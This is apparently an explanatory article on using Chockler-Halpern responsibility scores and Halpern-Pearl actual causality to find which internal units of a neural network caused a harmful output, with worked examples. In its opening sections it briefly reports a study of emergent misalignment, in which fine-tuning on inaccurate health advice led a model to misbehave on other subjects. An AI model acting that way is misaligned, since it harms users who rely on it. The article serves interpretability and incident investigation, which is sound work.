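# Chockler-Halpern responsibility scores for the internal causes of a harmful AI output

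## Networks as causal models and the question of which part caused an output

The degree of responsibility is a number from 0 to 1 that grades how far one event caused a particular outcome. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed it in 2004 to refine the yes-or-no question of whether something was a cause. The number falls as more other things have to change before the outcome depends on the event. The score belongs to the study of actual causality, a field between philosophy, law and computer science that asks what caused a specific event, such as a fire or a car accident. Researchers have recently begun to apply this field to neural networks. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026), a position paper on robots, proposes using the score to grade how far internal components of a network caused a given malfunction. Other researchers use simpler measurements of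 each component's effect instead. It is also unclear whether the hypothetical internal states behind such scores mean anything definite.

When a chatbot tells a user to swallow a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, the company can replay the conversation and inspect every number the network computed. Its investigators want to know which internal parts caused the answer and how much each contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI studied a similar problem in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Extra training had taught their model to give inaccurate health information, and it had begun to misbehave on other subjects too. The model sometimes gave an acceptable answer and sometimes a bad one to the same prompt, so they collected 35 such pairs and searched for the internal features that made the bad answers more likely.

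### Causal models, with a forest fire

Stating the investigators' question precisely requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from the others. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, gives the standard example of a forest that either lightning or an arsonist's match could set on fire. The variables $L$ (lightning), $ML$ (a lit match) and $F$ (fire) each take the value 0 or 1. Either one of the first two is enough to start the fire, so $F = \max(L, ML)$. The model treats dry wood, oxygen and whatever led the arsonist to act as background conditions. A setting of these conditions is called a context, and in a given context the equations give every variable exactly one value.

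The equals sign here works in one direction only, like an assignment in a programming language. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation, setting the variable to a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. Setting $L$ to 0 reduces the fire's equation to $F = ML$. Setting $F$ to 0, as a fire brigade might, doesn't change the lightning or the match.

Suppose the sky is clear and the arsonist drops the match. The forest would not have burned if the match had stayed unlit, so the match is a but-for cause, an event whose change alone would have prevented the outcome. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that courts also test for but-for causes. If lightning strikes too, removing either the lightning or the match would still leave the forest burning. Neither is then a but-for cause, yet it would be odd to conclude that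 nothing caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl wrote their definition of an actual cause for such cases, and the responsibility score builds on that definition.

Halpern and Pearl also concede that every verdict is relative to a model, and that two closely related models can yield different verdicts on whether one event caused another. They regard this as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. This matters for networks because someone still has to choose the variables.

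### A network's forward pass is already a causal model

Nobody has the equations of a real forest. Anyone who holds a neural network's weights has the equations of the network, all of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example small enough to write out in full, a two-layer network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

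$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$$

ReLU turns a negative number into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the input (3, 1), the three hidden neurons take the values 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3, which is correct. This forward pass, the computation from input to output, is already a causal model, with the input as the context and the neurons and the output as the variables. Setting $h_1$ to 0 is an intervention, and it lowers the output to 2.

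Larger networks can be described in the same way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a general feedforward network in the same form and notes that it contains no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every internal value. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision. Researchers who study the weather, the brain or the economy cannot do this. Geiger and colleagues add that all the low-level causal facts about a network are in a sense already known, but that they take the form of vectors and matrices, which explain nothing to a human being.

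Language models bring two complications. First, they produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and take each new token as further input, so a change at the third word can alter everything after it. Ko handles the same loop in robots, where each movement changes what the camera records next, by unrolling the whole episode into one causal model with a separate variable for each component at each step. Second, language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the random seed has to be part of the context. In the OpenAI experiment, the same prompt could lead to a good answer or a bad one, so the prompt alone did not determine whether any harm occurred.

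### The candidate units

A unit, in what follows, is any internal part that might take the blame, and its activation is the number or vector it takes on a given input. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer offers several kinds of unit. Its backbone is the residual stream, a long vector for each token position, to which every layer adds something. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes one layer, normalisation steps aside, as

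$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$. The attention term comes from a handful of attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The feed-forward term is a sum over neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each, which makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

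An investigator could also name the stream itself as the cause, but would learn little. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, their survey of such units, that a full layer is a bottleneck through which all the information must pass. Replacing the layer's output with its output from another input makes the network give the other input's answer, so the layer is a cause of every output.

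Neurons are fine enough to be informative, but they have the opposite defect because networks generally use distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units carries a piece of information and each unit takes part in many patterns. Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Attention heads usually mix functions too. So the chatbot may have no single neuron for "overdose".

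For this reason many researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as $0.8\,h_1 - 0.3\,h_2$, and it can line up with a concept when no single neuron does. Since there are infinitely many directions, something has to propose a list, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of a very large stock and then to rebuild the original from them. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give its two steps as

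$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

with a training penalty both for poor reconstruction and for large total activity in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is an autoencoder latent, and each latent has its own direction in the original network. The stock can be enormous: OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an autoencoder with two million latents for one middle layer of the base model of GPT-4o. None of those latents appears in GPT-4o's own equations.

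### Patching and ablation

Two families of experiment carry out such interventions. One of them, activation patching, replaces an activation with one recorded on another input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with subject-verb agreement. The experimenter runs the network on "The managers" and records a unit's activation, then runs it on "The manager" and measures how strongly its output favors "is" over "are". The experimenter then runs "The manager" again with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. The resulting change in how strongly the output favors "is" is the unit's indirect effect, which can be large. Cirillo and colleagues took a network that correctly classified a recording of rain and replaced the output of its first feed-forward block with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002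 to 7.753, enough to change the classification.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution without targeting a particular alternative. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference collection of inputs. Resampling ablation takes the value from another input, and is the same as patching when that input is a chosen contrast. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads, splits a head's activation into an average part and a part that varies with the input, and notes that zero ablation deletes both while mean ablation deletes only the varying part. Zero has no special significance for most units, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value. Mueller remarks that autoencoder latents are the exception because they are normally zero.

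The small network above shows how much this can matter. The input is again (3, 1), and the reference collection is (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (5, 1), over which $h_1$ averages 1.5.

| Intervention on $h_1$ | New value of $h_1$ | Output (originally 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Resampling from (5, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Removing the same neuron on the same input lowers the output by 1, lowers it by a quarter or raises it by 1, depending on the replacement value. A unit passes the but-for test if any permitted alternative value would have prevented the outcome, but each ablation tries only one value. An ablation that fails to prevent the outcome therefore does not rule the unit out as a cause. An ablation that does prevent it is not always proof that the unit is a cause, because the replacement value may be an off-distribution activation, an internal state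 unlike those that real inputs produce. For example, setting $h_3$ to 0 lowers the output to 1, but no pair of positive numbers makes $h_3$ equal 0.

### Which parts usually matter, and which parts caused this

Philosophers have long distinguished general causal claims from singular ones. Halpern's example of a general claim is that smoking causes lung cancer. His example of a singular claim is that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The singular claim can be false even though the general one is true. Someone investigating one dangerous answer is looking for a singular claim.

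Interpretability research mostly delivers general ones. Mueller and colleagues say that recent work leans towards explaining a behaviour across many examples, and the usual score has the averaging built in. Asiaee sets out a common version of it. Let $g$ measure the behaviour of interest. Run a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then run the corrupted prompt once more with the clean activation patched in:

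$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch restored none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it restored all of it. Researchers then report the mean of $\Delta$ over many pairs of prompts.

*Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a web page, gives the example of a head that averages 0.5 over a hundred inputs. The head may contribute moderately every time, or it may be decisive on fifty inputs and irrelevant on the other fifty. The average cannot distinguish these cases, however precisely it is estimated. If the painkiller answer came from one of the hundred inputs, then in the second case the head was either decisive or irrelevant to that answer, and 0.5 is wrong either way. The same page lists a script that would sort inputs by their actual causes, but it is only a stub.

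The OpenAI study falls between the two questions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend their method for estimating which latents "actually caused a given completion", and the calculation starts from one completion. But they then average over the tokens of the prompt and over all the pairs to reduce noise and focus on the behaviour. The resulting list shows what the bad answers had in common. A latent that was crucial to just one of the 35 answers would probably rank low, even if that answer were the one under investigation.

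Some studies do examine the causes of individual predictions. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's definition to them, but looks for causes only among the inputs. Oskin examines the network's internal components and reports that, for a typical single prediction of one small model, 53 components carry 90% of the net push towards the chosen token, 13 are necessary, meaning that removing them changes the token, and 8 suffice to produce it when every other component at that position is set to zero. All three counts are defensible answers to how many parts were behind the output, though the largest is more than six times the smallest. An investigator asking about a single output still has to choose among them.

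### The harm condition

Halpern's definition requires an outcome that is either true or false, such as whether the forest burned. A chatbot's answer is a string of text, and what researchers measure inside the network is usually a score or a probability. Applying the definition therefore requires a harm condition, which is a yes-or-no test of whether an output counts as the harmful one under investigation. The test is simple in Ko's work, where it is whether a robot came within 0.3 metres of a person. For text, it might be a list of forbidden doses, a doctor's judgement, or a second language model with written instructions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used GPT-5 with a rubric to grade the answers their model gave under intervention.

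If the investigators define the harm as the exact wording of the painkiller answer, almost any disturbance inside the network may change a word somewhere. A great many units will then pass the but-for test, including units that only chose between "pills" and "tablets". If the harm is instead any dangerous dose, however phrased, fewer units will count as causes because the outcome is much harder to change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank latents by an estimate of how much less probable one particular completion becomes when a latent drops to its average. This estimate does not measure whether the answer stays dangerous, since that completion can become very improbable while an equally dangerous one takes its place.

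When harm is defined as a score above a threshold, the choice of threshold also affects which parts count as causes. In the small network with input (3, 1), setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 2. If outputs above 2.5 count as harmful, $h_1$ is therefore a but-for cause. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, $h_1$ is not a but-for cause, because it cannot go below zero and so changing it alone cannot bring the output below 2.

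## How the Chockler-Halpern score is defined

With the threshold at 1.5, no change to $h_1$ alone would have prevented the harm. But if $h_3$ had been 2.5 instead of 4, changing $h_1$ from its actual value of 2 to 0 would have lowered the output from 2.25 to 1.25, which is below the threshold. Halpern and Pearl count an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency that meets their conditions. A contingency is a set of other variables that the investigator changes or holds fixed during the test. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern grade a cause by how many changes the contingency needs.

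### The conditions for an actual cause

Let $\varphi$ stand for the outcome, which for a network is the harm condition. The expression $[X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is false after an intervention that sets $X$ to $x'$. Chockler and Halpern use the original version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. In that version, the event $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$, in a given causal model and context, if it meets three conditions:

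- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual case.
- AC2: The variables divide into two groups, $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ in $Z$, and there are values $x'$ and $w'$ such that
  - (a) $[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $[X \leftarrow x,\ W \leftarrow w',\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $Z'$ of the other variables in $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for their actual values.
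- AC3: $X$ is minimal. If it consists of several variables, no smaller selection of them meets AC2.

AC2 is the most difficult condition. The group $W$ is the contingency, and $Z$ contains the variables through which $X$ affects the outcome. Part (a) applies the but-for test with the variables in $W$ set to $w'$. Part (b) requires that the outcome still occur under those settings when $X$ has its actual value, even if some of the variables in $Z$ are also returned to their actual values. This ensures that changing $W$ does not prevent the outcome by itself. AC3 removes irrelevant details from the cause, such as a sneeze that accompanies the dropping of a match.

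In the forest with both lightning and a lit match, putting the match in $W$ and setting it to 0 shows that the lightning is a cause, because the fire then depends on the lightning, and the lightning is enough to start it. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the match is also a cause. In the small network, $h_1$ qualifies as a cause when $W$ contains $h_3$ and $w'$ is 2.5. Setting $h_3$ to 0 instead would fail part (b), because the output would drop to 1 and the harm would disappear with $h_1$ still at 2.

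Halpern describes a case from Hopkins and Pearl in which the original version gives a bad answer. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires a different gun. In this case, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C loads and fires. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. An investigator could make the same mistake with a network by blaming an attention head for information that no later component used. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) to require that the outcome still occur even when only some of the variables in $W$ take their altered values. If C does not fire and B still does not fire, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

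Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler and stricter. A contingency may no longer give other variables new values. It may only hold them at the values they actually had while $X$ changes, so part (a) becomes

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$$

where $w^*$ stands for the actual values of $W$. Part (b) drops out, because holding variables at their actual values cannot remove an outcome that actually occurred.

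Under the modified definition, the lightning in the burning forest is no longer a cause on its own, because the match would have to change as well. The cause is the lightning and the match together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. He proves that every such part is also a cause under both earlier versions, so the modification never adds a cause. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue for a definition beyond showing that it is useful, and he does not claim to have found the right one.

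Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to the modified version using a variant of the prisoner story in which C fires only if B does not. The prisoner would have lived if A had left the gun unloaded and B had pulled the trigger, because C would not have fired. Neither change is enough without the other, so A's loading and B's failure to fire together form a cause, and A's loading is part of it. Beckers thinks this is wrong, because the gun that A loaded never went off. He prefers a definition on which a cause must be a necessary member of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. The objection also applies to neural networks, because they contain backups, as C is for B in this variant.

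### From cause to score

Chockler and Halpern turn the original definition into a number. Among all the contingencies that satisfy AC2, find the one that changes the fewest variables in $W$ from their actual values, and let $k$ be the number it changes. The degree of responsibility of $X = x$ for $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 if $X = x$ is not a cause at all.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched to his opponent, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of his remaining supporters could have reversed the result. So $k$ is 5, and each voter has a score of 1/6. If Mr. B actually wins 6–5, each of his six voters is a but-for cause, so $k$ is 0 and the score is 1. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter's score would be 1/501.

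The scores need not add up to 1, so they cannot be read as shares of responsibility. The scores of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. In a later review of this work, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) warns that the score does not behave like a probability either. An investigator who finds that an attention head scores 1/2 therefore cannot conclude that half of the harm came from elsewhere.

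The score for the modified definition has to count differently, because causes can now contain several events and contingencies change nothing. It is

$$\frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of variables in a cause that includes the event and $|W|$ is the number of variables held fixed, chosen to make the total as small as possible. In the 11–0 election, any six voters together are a cause and nobody else needs to be held fixed, so each voter again scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election each winning voter again scores 1.

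The two versions can also disagree. Halpern reports an example from Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under either version, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. If a candidate C is added and receives no votes, B's two voters become causes under the original definition. Had eight of A's supporters switched to C, the count would have been 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by also switching to C. That contingency takes eight changes, so each of B's voters scores 1/9 for A's victory. Under the modified definition they still score 0. The original score can thus depend on options that nobody chose. This matters a lot for networks, because a neuron could in principle have taken any of a vast number of other values.

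The score also depends on the choice of variables. Chockler and Halpern model the 11–0 election again, with one variable for voter 1 and another for the other ten ballots together. One change to the second variable can now switch five ballots at once, so voter 1's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2 although the election is the same. They say responsibility is even more sensitive to such choices than causation is. Investigators face the same choice when they decide whether to treat the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small as 3,072 variables or one.

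### The rock throwers and allowable settings

In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. A naive model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle:

$$BS = \max(ST, BT)$$

The naive model has the same structure as the forest fire example. Each throw becomes decisive once the other is cancelled, so Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. Billy's score is wrong because his rock never touched the bottle, but the model has no variable for whether a rock hit.

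A better model adds $SH$ for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and $BH$ for Billy's rock hitting it:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\ 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH)$$

Billy's rock now hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. His throw could make a difference only if Suzy did not throw. But $BH$ was actually 0, and part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when $BH$ is set back to 0. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit, the bottle does not shatter. So Billy's throw is not a cause, and its score is 0.

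Suzy's score is less clear. Cancelling Billy's throw makes hers decisive after one change, which gives 1/2. Her throw is also decisive with no changes if $BT$ is held at 1 and $BH$ at 0, their actual values. Without her throw, no rock then hits the bottle and it survives, so $k$ is 0 and Suzy scores 1. But this requires Billy, who never misses, to throw at an intact bottle and miss.

Chockler and Halpern call that setting "somewhat unreasonable". They exclude it with a refinement that Halpern and Pearl had already proposed. The modeller lists the allowable settings, and a contingency counts only if it is allowable whether the candidate cause takes its actual value or the alternative value. If Billy's impossible miss is not allowable, Suzy's score falls back to 1/2.

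A score of 1 therefore does not prove that something was a but-for cause. Suzy can score 1 even though the bottle would have shattered without her. Similarly, a unit can score 1 even if switching it off would not have prevented the harmful output, because the score may be calculated with a backup held at a value it would not have kept.

Under the modified definition Suzy scores 1/2, because $BH$ has to be held fixed and the formula counts it. The difference grows with the size of the model. If an output depends on an attention head only when ten others are frozen at their actual values, that head's original score is 1 and its modified score is 1/11. The modified definition also relies on an impossible setting, in which Billy throws and misses, to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Without that setting, the smallest cause would be Suzy's and Billy's throws together.

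No fixed list of allowable settings gives the right answer in every case, as Halpern (2008) shows in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* with a hospital example. Billy is ill, one of a hundred doctors is assigned to treat him, and nobody does. We want to blame the assigned doctor, not the other ninety-nine. The situation in which doctor 2 is assigned to Billy and treats him has to be allowable, or doctor 2 could never be at fault for neglecting a patient. But if it is always allowable, doctor 2's inaction is a cause of Billy's illness even when doctor 1 was assigned. What is allowable therefore has to depend on what actually happened. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and accepts only contingencies at least as normal as the actual case. He admits in the 2014 review that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom, since a suitable ranking can make almost any causal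 claim false.

### Three units that can only be zeroed

A small network shows how the score works on internal components. Three units feed into a sum, and the output is harmful when the sum is at least 1. On the input under investigation, the activations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The only permitted intervention is zero ablation.

| Units set to zero | Sum | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | Yes |
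| Unit 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Unit 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Unit 3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.3 | No |
| Units 1 and 3 | 0.9 | No |
| Units 2 and 3 | 0.9 | No |

If an investigator ablates only one of the three units, the output stays harmful, so none of them is a but-for cause, as with the lightning and the match.

To score unit 1, we set unit 2 to zero as the contingency. The sum is then 1.2, which is still harmful, so part (b) holds. Zeroing unit 1 as well lowers the sum to 0.3, so part (a) holds too. The contingency took one change, so unit 1 scores 1/2, and unit 2 scores the same by symmetry. Unit 3 also scores 1/2, because with unit 2 zeroed, zeroing unit 3 lowers the sum from 1.2 to 0.9, which is no longer harmful. The modified definition gives the same scores, because each pair of units is a cause with two members. With only zeroing allowed, the output is harmful whenever at least two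 of the three units are active, so the case is equivalent to a majority vote that went 3–0.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure fault tolerance. If a component scores 1, the outcome may depend on it alone, so an engineer who wants a reliable system should make sure that no component scores high. Here the reliable outcome is the harmful one. No unit scores above 1/2, so disabling a single unit will not stop the network from producing the same output on the same input. This is useful for a company to know, but the one-at-a-time ablations would also have shown it. The score also shows that each of the three units belongs to at least one smallest repair. Finding this took only seven sums here, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of units.

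### Criticality and size

Unit 3 also shows a weakness of the score, because its activation is a third the size of the others but it scores the same. Chockler and Halpern concede that their score measures how close an event was to being critical, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They compare the only voter in a 1–0 election with a winning voter in a 100–99 election. Both score 1, although ninety-nine other people voted the same way as the second. At the time, Halpern was working with I. Gilboa on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players.

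Chockler and Halpern's example about size seems to contain a slip. Two people leave garbage on the same porch, 900 pounds from the first and 100 from the second. The porch can hold at most 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern write that both people have a score of 1/2, and that people would intuitively hold the first person more responsible. But the porch would have held under either load alone, so each load is a but-for cause, $k$ is 0, and each person scores 1 by their definition. The figure of 1/2 appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It would be correct if the porch could hold less than 100 pounds, because either load would then have been enough to collapse it.

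The complaint about size survives the correction, because two loads as unequal as these still get equal scores. To fix it, Chockler and Halpern propose giving each variable a weight $wt$ and defining the score as

$$\frac{wt(X)}{wt(W) + wt(X)}$$

where $W$ is the contingency with the smallest total weight. On the weak porch this gives 0.9 to the 900 pounds and 0.1 to the 100 pounds, as intended. On the porch in their example it changes nothing. The contingency is empty, $wt(W)$ is 0, and both people still score 1.

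Ten years later, Halpern seems comfortable with that result. His 2014 review describes a vote in which one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, and together they defeat a third voter who controls 10. He says many people would find it reasonable to give both winners a score of 1. The case has the same structure as the 999-pound porch, since neither block is enough to win without the other.

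For the three units, using the activations as weights gives scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. These look more sensible than 0.5 for each unit, but only because the example adds the activations directly. In a real network, a small activation can have a large effect if the connection weights after it are large. The modeller would have to choose the weights for the score, which Halpern notes is an extra demand.

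Halpern also shows that the effect of a block's size on the scores depends on the permitted values. Suppose that only the voters with 8 and 3 votes take part and both choose Mr. B. If neither can split a block, the larger voter decides the outcome and scores 1, and the smaller scores 0. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter scores 1/2, because the larger could have divided 4–4. The smaller voter would score the same with a single vote against a block of 1,000. Halpern suggests counting instead how many alternatives make a voter critical. Three of the eight other ways to cast the larger block make the smaller voter critical, which would give that voter a score of 3/8.

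Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". The theory of causation does not require $1/(k+1)$, and he mentions $1/2^k$ as an alternative that sometimes fits intuition better. He cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the formula does, and later experiments in which the number of routes to a critical situation also mattered. For an investigation, the score's ranking of units is therefore more meaningful than the exact fractions. Both $1/(k+1)$ and $1/2^k$ give the same ranking, but weights can change it.

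### Blame, and whose beliefs count

The degree of responsibility assumes that the model and the context are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame for people who are unsure about either. Let $K$ be the set of situations that someone considers possible, where each situation is a causal model $M$ with a context $u$, and let $\Pr$ be the probability that the person gives to each. The degree of blame for setting $X$ to $x$ is the expected degree of responsibility, written $dr$:

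$$\sum_{(M,u) \in K} dr\big((M_{X \leftarrow x},\, u),\ X = x,\ \varphi\big)\,\Pr(M,u)$$

where $M_{X \leftarrow x}$ is the model after the action.

Suppose a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought he had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

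The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs go into the formula, and on when those beliefs are held. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, the degree of blame is 0 according to the doctor's actual beliefs at the time. A lawyer could reply that the side effects were well documented, and that the blame is high according to the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. The doctor's beliefs after the death are a third set. Legal theorists have treated all three as relevant.

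The score does not measure moral responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions open to the agent. In one of their examples, a curious child pokes at the trigger of a gun and kills a parent. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but the degree of blame may well be 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) later defined blameworthiness and intention separately in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Legal liability can also differ from the score. If two rocks hit a bottle at once and either would have broken it, each thrower scores 1/2, but under American tort law the owner may be able to recover the full price from one of them.

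A neuron has no beliefs, so the blame formula has to use another agent's. One option is to use the developers' beliefs. What they knew or should have known before release bears on whether they were to blame for releasing the model. But the action in the formula is then the release, so the score applies to the company's decision and not to any neuron. Another option is to use the beliefs of the AI system as a whole. Beckers defines moral responsibility for such systems by three conditions: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. He counts any action as under the system's control if it results from the program running correctly. Even on this undemanding view of agency, the system as a whole chooses among actions and holds beliefs, so a neuron inside it can meet only the causal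 condition.

The investigators' own beliefs are the most useful ones for scoring a neuron. If they have the weights, the input and the random seed, they know the situation exactly, and the degree of blame equals the degree of responsibility. The two can differ when part of the record is missing. Suppose the company kept the input to the three-unit network but lost the seed, and two seeds are equally likely. Under one, the activations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and unit 3 scores 1/2. Under the other, unit 2 is at 0, the sum is 1.2, and zeroing unit 3 alone prevents the harm, so it scores 1. The investigators should then give unit 3 a degree of blame of 3/4, the average of the two scores, although its actual degree of responsibility is either 1/2 or 1.

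## The case for scoring internal components

If singular causation can be tested rigorously anywhere, it can be tested in a network that investigators can rerun. With the weights, the input and the random seed, they can change an internal component, run the network again and apply the harm condition to the new output. Each run tests a counterfactual about that particular output, so they don't have to rely on averages over similar cases. A court deciding whether a drug killed a patient can't give the same patient a different drug, so it has to estimate what would have happened from other patients and expert opinion.

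The replay also has to match the original run's numerical settings. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) repeated some interventions on three small language models with a different batch size, which is the number of inputs the hardware processes together. Rounding alone shifted the gap between the scores of two candidate answers by as much as 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model, which could reverse a close decision. A company that wants to investigate later should therefore keep these settings along with the seed.

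### What investigators would use it for

In a November 2026 position paper, Ko reads the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems, which can include autonomous robots, to investigate serious incidents, report them and take corrective action. Retraining the whole model is expensive and may not remove the fault. Ko concludes that providers need to know which internal components caused the failure, and to what degree, so that they can repair those components.

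The degree of responsibility matters because of backups. Ko uses the modified score, which falls with each backup the investigator has to hold fixed, so an engineer can use it to estimate how many other parts obstruct a repair.

Legal liability is a less direct reason to score components. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) lists legal responsibility and moral blame among the uses of actual causation. A neuron can't be held liable, so its score matters in court only if someone can connect the neuron to a person or a company. Suppose one firm trained a base model and another trained it further for medical advice. If the highest-scoring units in the painkiller case did nothing dangerous before the second round of training, that would be evidence against the second firm. The scores alone would not be enough, because the link between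 the units and the training needs separate proof.

### Ko's query

Ko works with robot foundation models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. An investigator replays the whole episode in a deterministic simulator and applies the harm condition to it. Ko writes a question about the incident as

$$\mathcal{Q} = \langle X,\ x',\ W,\ Y \rangle$$

Here $X$ is the set of units to change, $x'$ is their counterfactual value, $W$ is the contingency, and $Y$ is the read-out, meaning whatever the investigator looks at afterwards. The query asks whether $Y$ changes when the investigator sets $X$ to $x'$ and holds $W$ at its actual values. This follows Halpern's modified definition. Ko calls a query well-specified if it meets four conditions:

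- Temporal scope: $X$ may include units at any step of the episode.
- Realizability: some history of observations could lead the network to produce $x'$.
- Searched contingency: the investigator looks for $W$ afresh in each incident.
- Rollout outcome: $Y$ is the harm condition, applied to the whole counterfactual episode.

In the painkiller answer, each step is a token. An investigator might change a unit at the token where the dose appears and check whether a different number is now most likely. This test has the wrong temporal scope and the wrong read-out, because the model could output a different number there and still recommend the dangerous dose two sentences later.

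Scoring a chatbot is easier than scoring a robot in one respect. Ko has to assume a faithful simulator of the physical world, but scoring a chatbot's answer to a single prompt requires only the tokens the network itself computes. Scoring an agent that browses websites or sends messages would again require a simulator.

### A robot that does not brake

Ko's example is a robot that starts 2 metres from a person and drives towards them at 1 metre per second. The incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. The simulation runs for 5 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and three components set the acceleration:

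$$a_t = -2\,h_t\,(1 - s_t) + g_t, \qquad g_t = 4\max(0,\ 1 - v_t)$$

The hazard latent $h$ is 1 when a person is in view, and it signals the robot to brake. The suppressor $s$ blocks the braking while the robot has a task to finish. The drive $g$ accelerates the robot whenever its speed $v$ falls below 1. In the actual episode, $h$ and $s$ are both 1 throughout, so the robot never brakes or slows down, and the drive never accelerates it. The robot covers the 1.7 metres in 1.7 seconds.

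| Intervention | Effect on the robot | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 1 m/s | At 1.7 s |
| Suppressor off for the first step | Slows to 0.8 m/s, then recovers | At 1.8 s |
| Suppressor off at every step | Settles at 0.5 m/s | At 3.3 s |
| Suppressor off at every step, drive held at 0 | Brakes to a halt | None |

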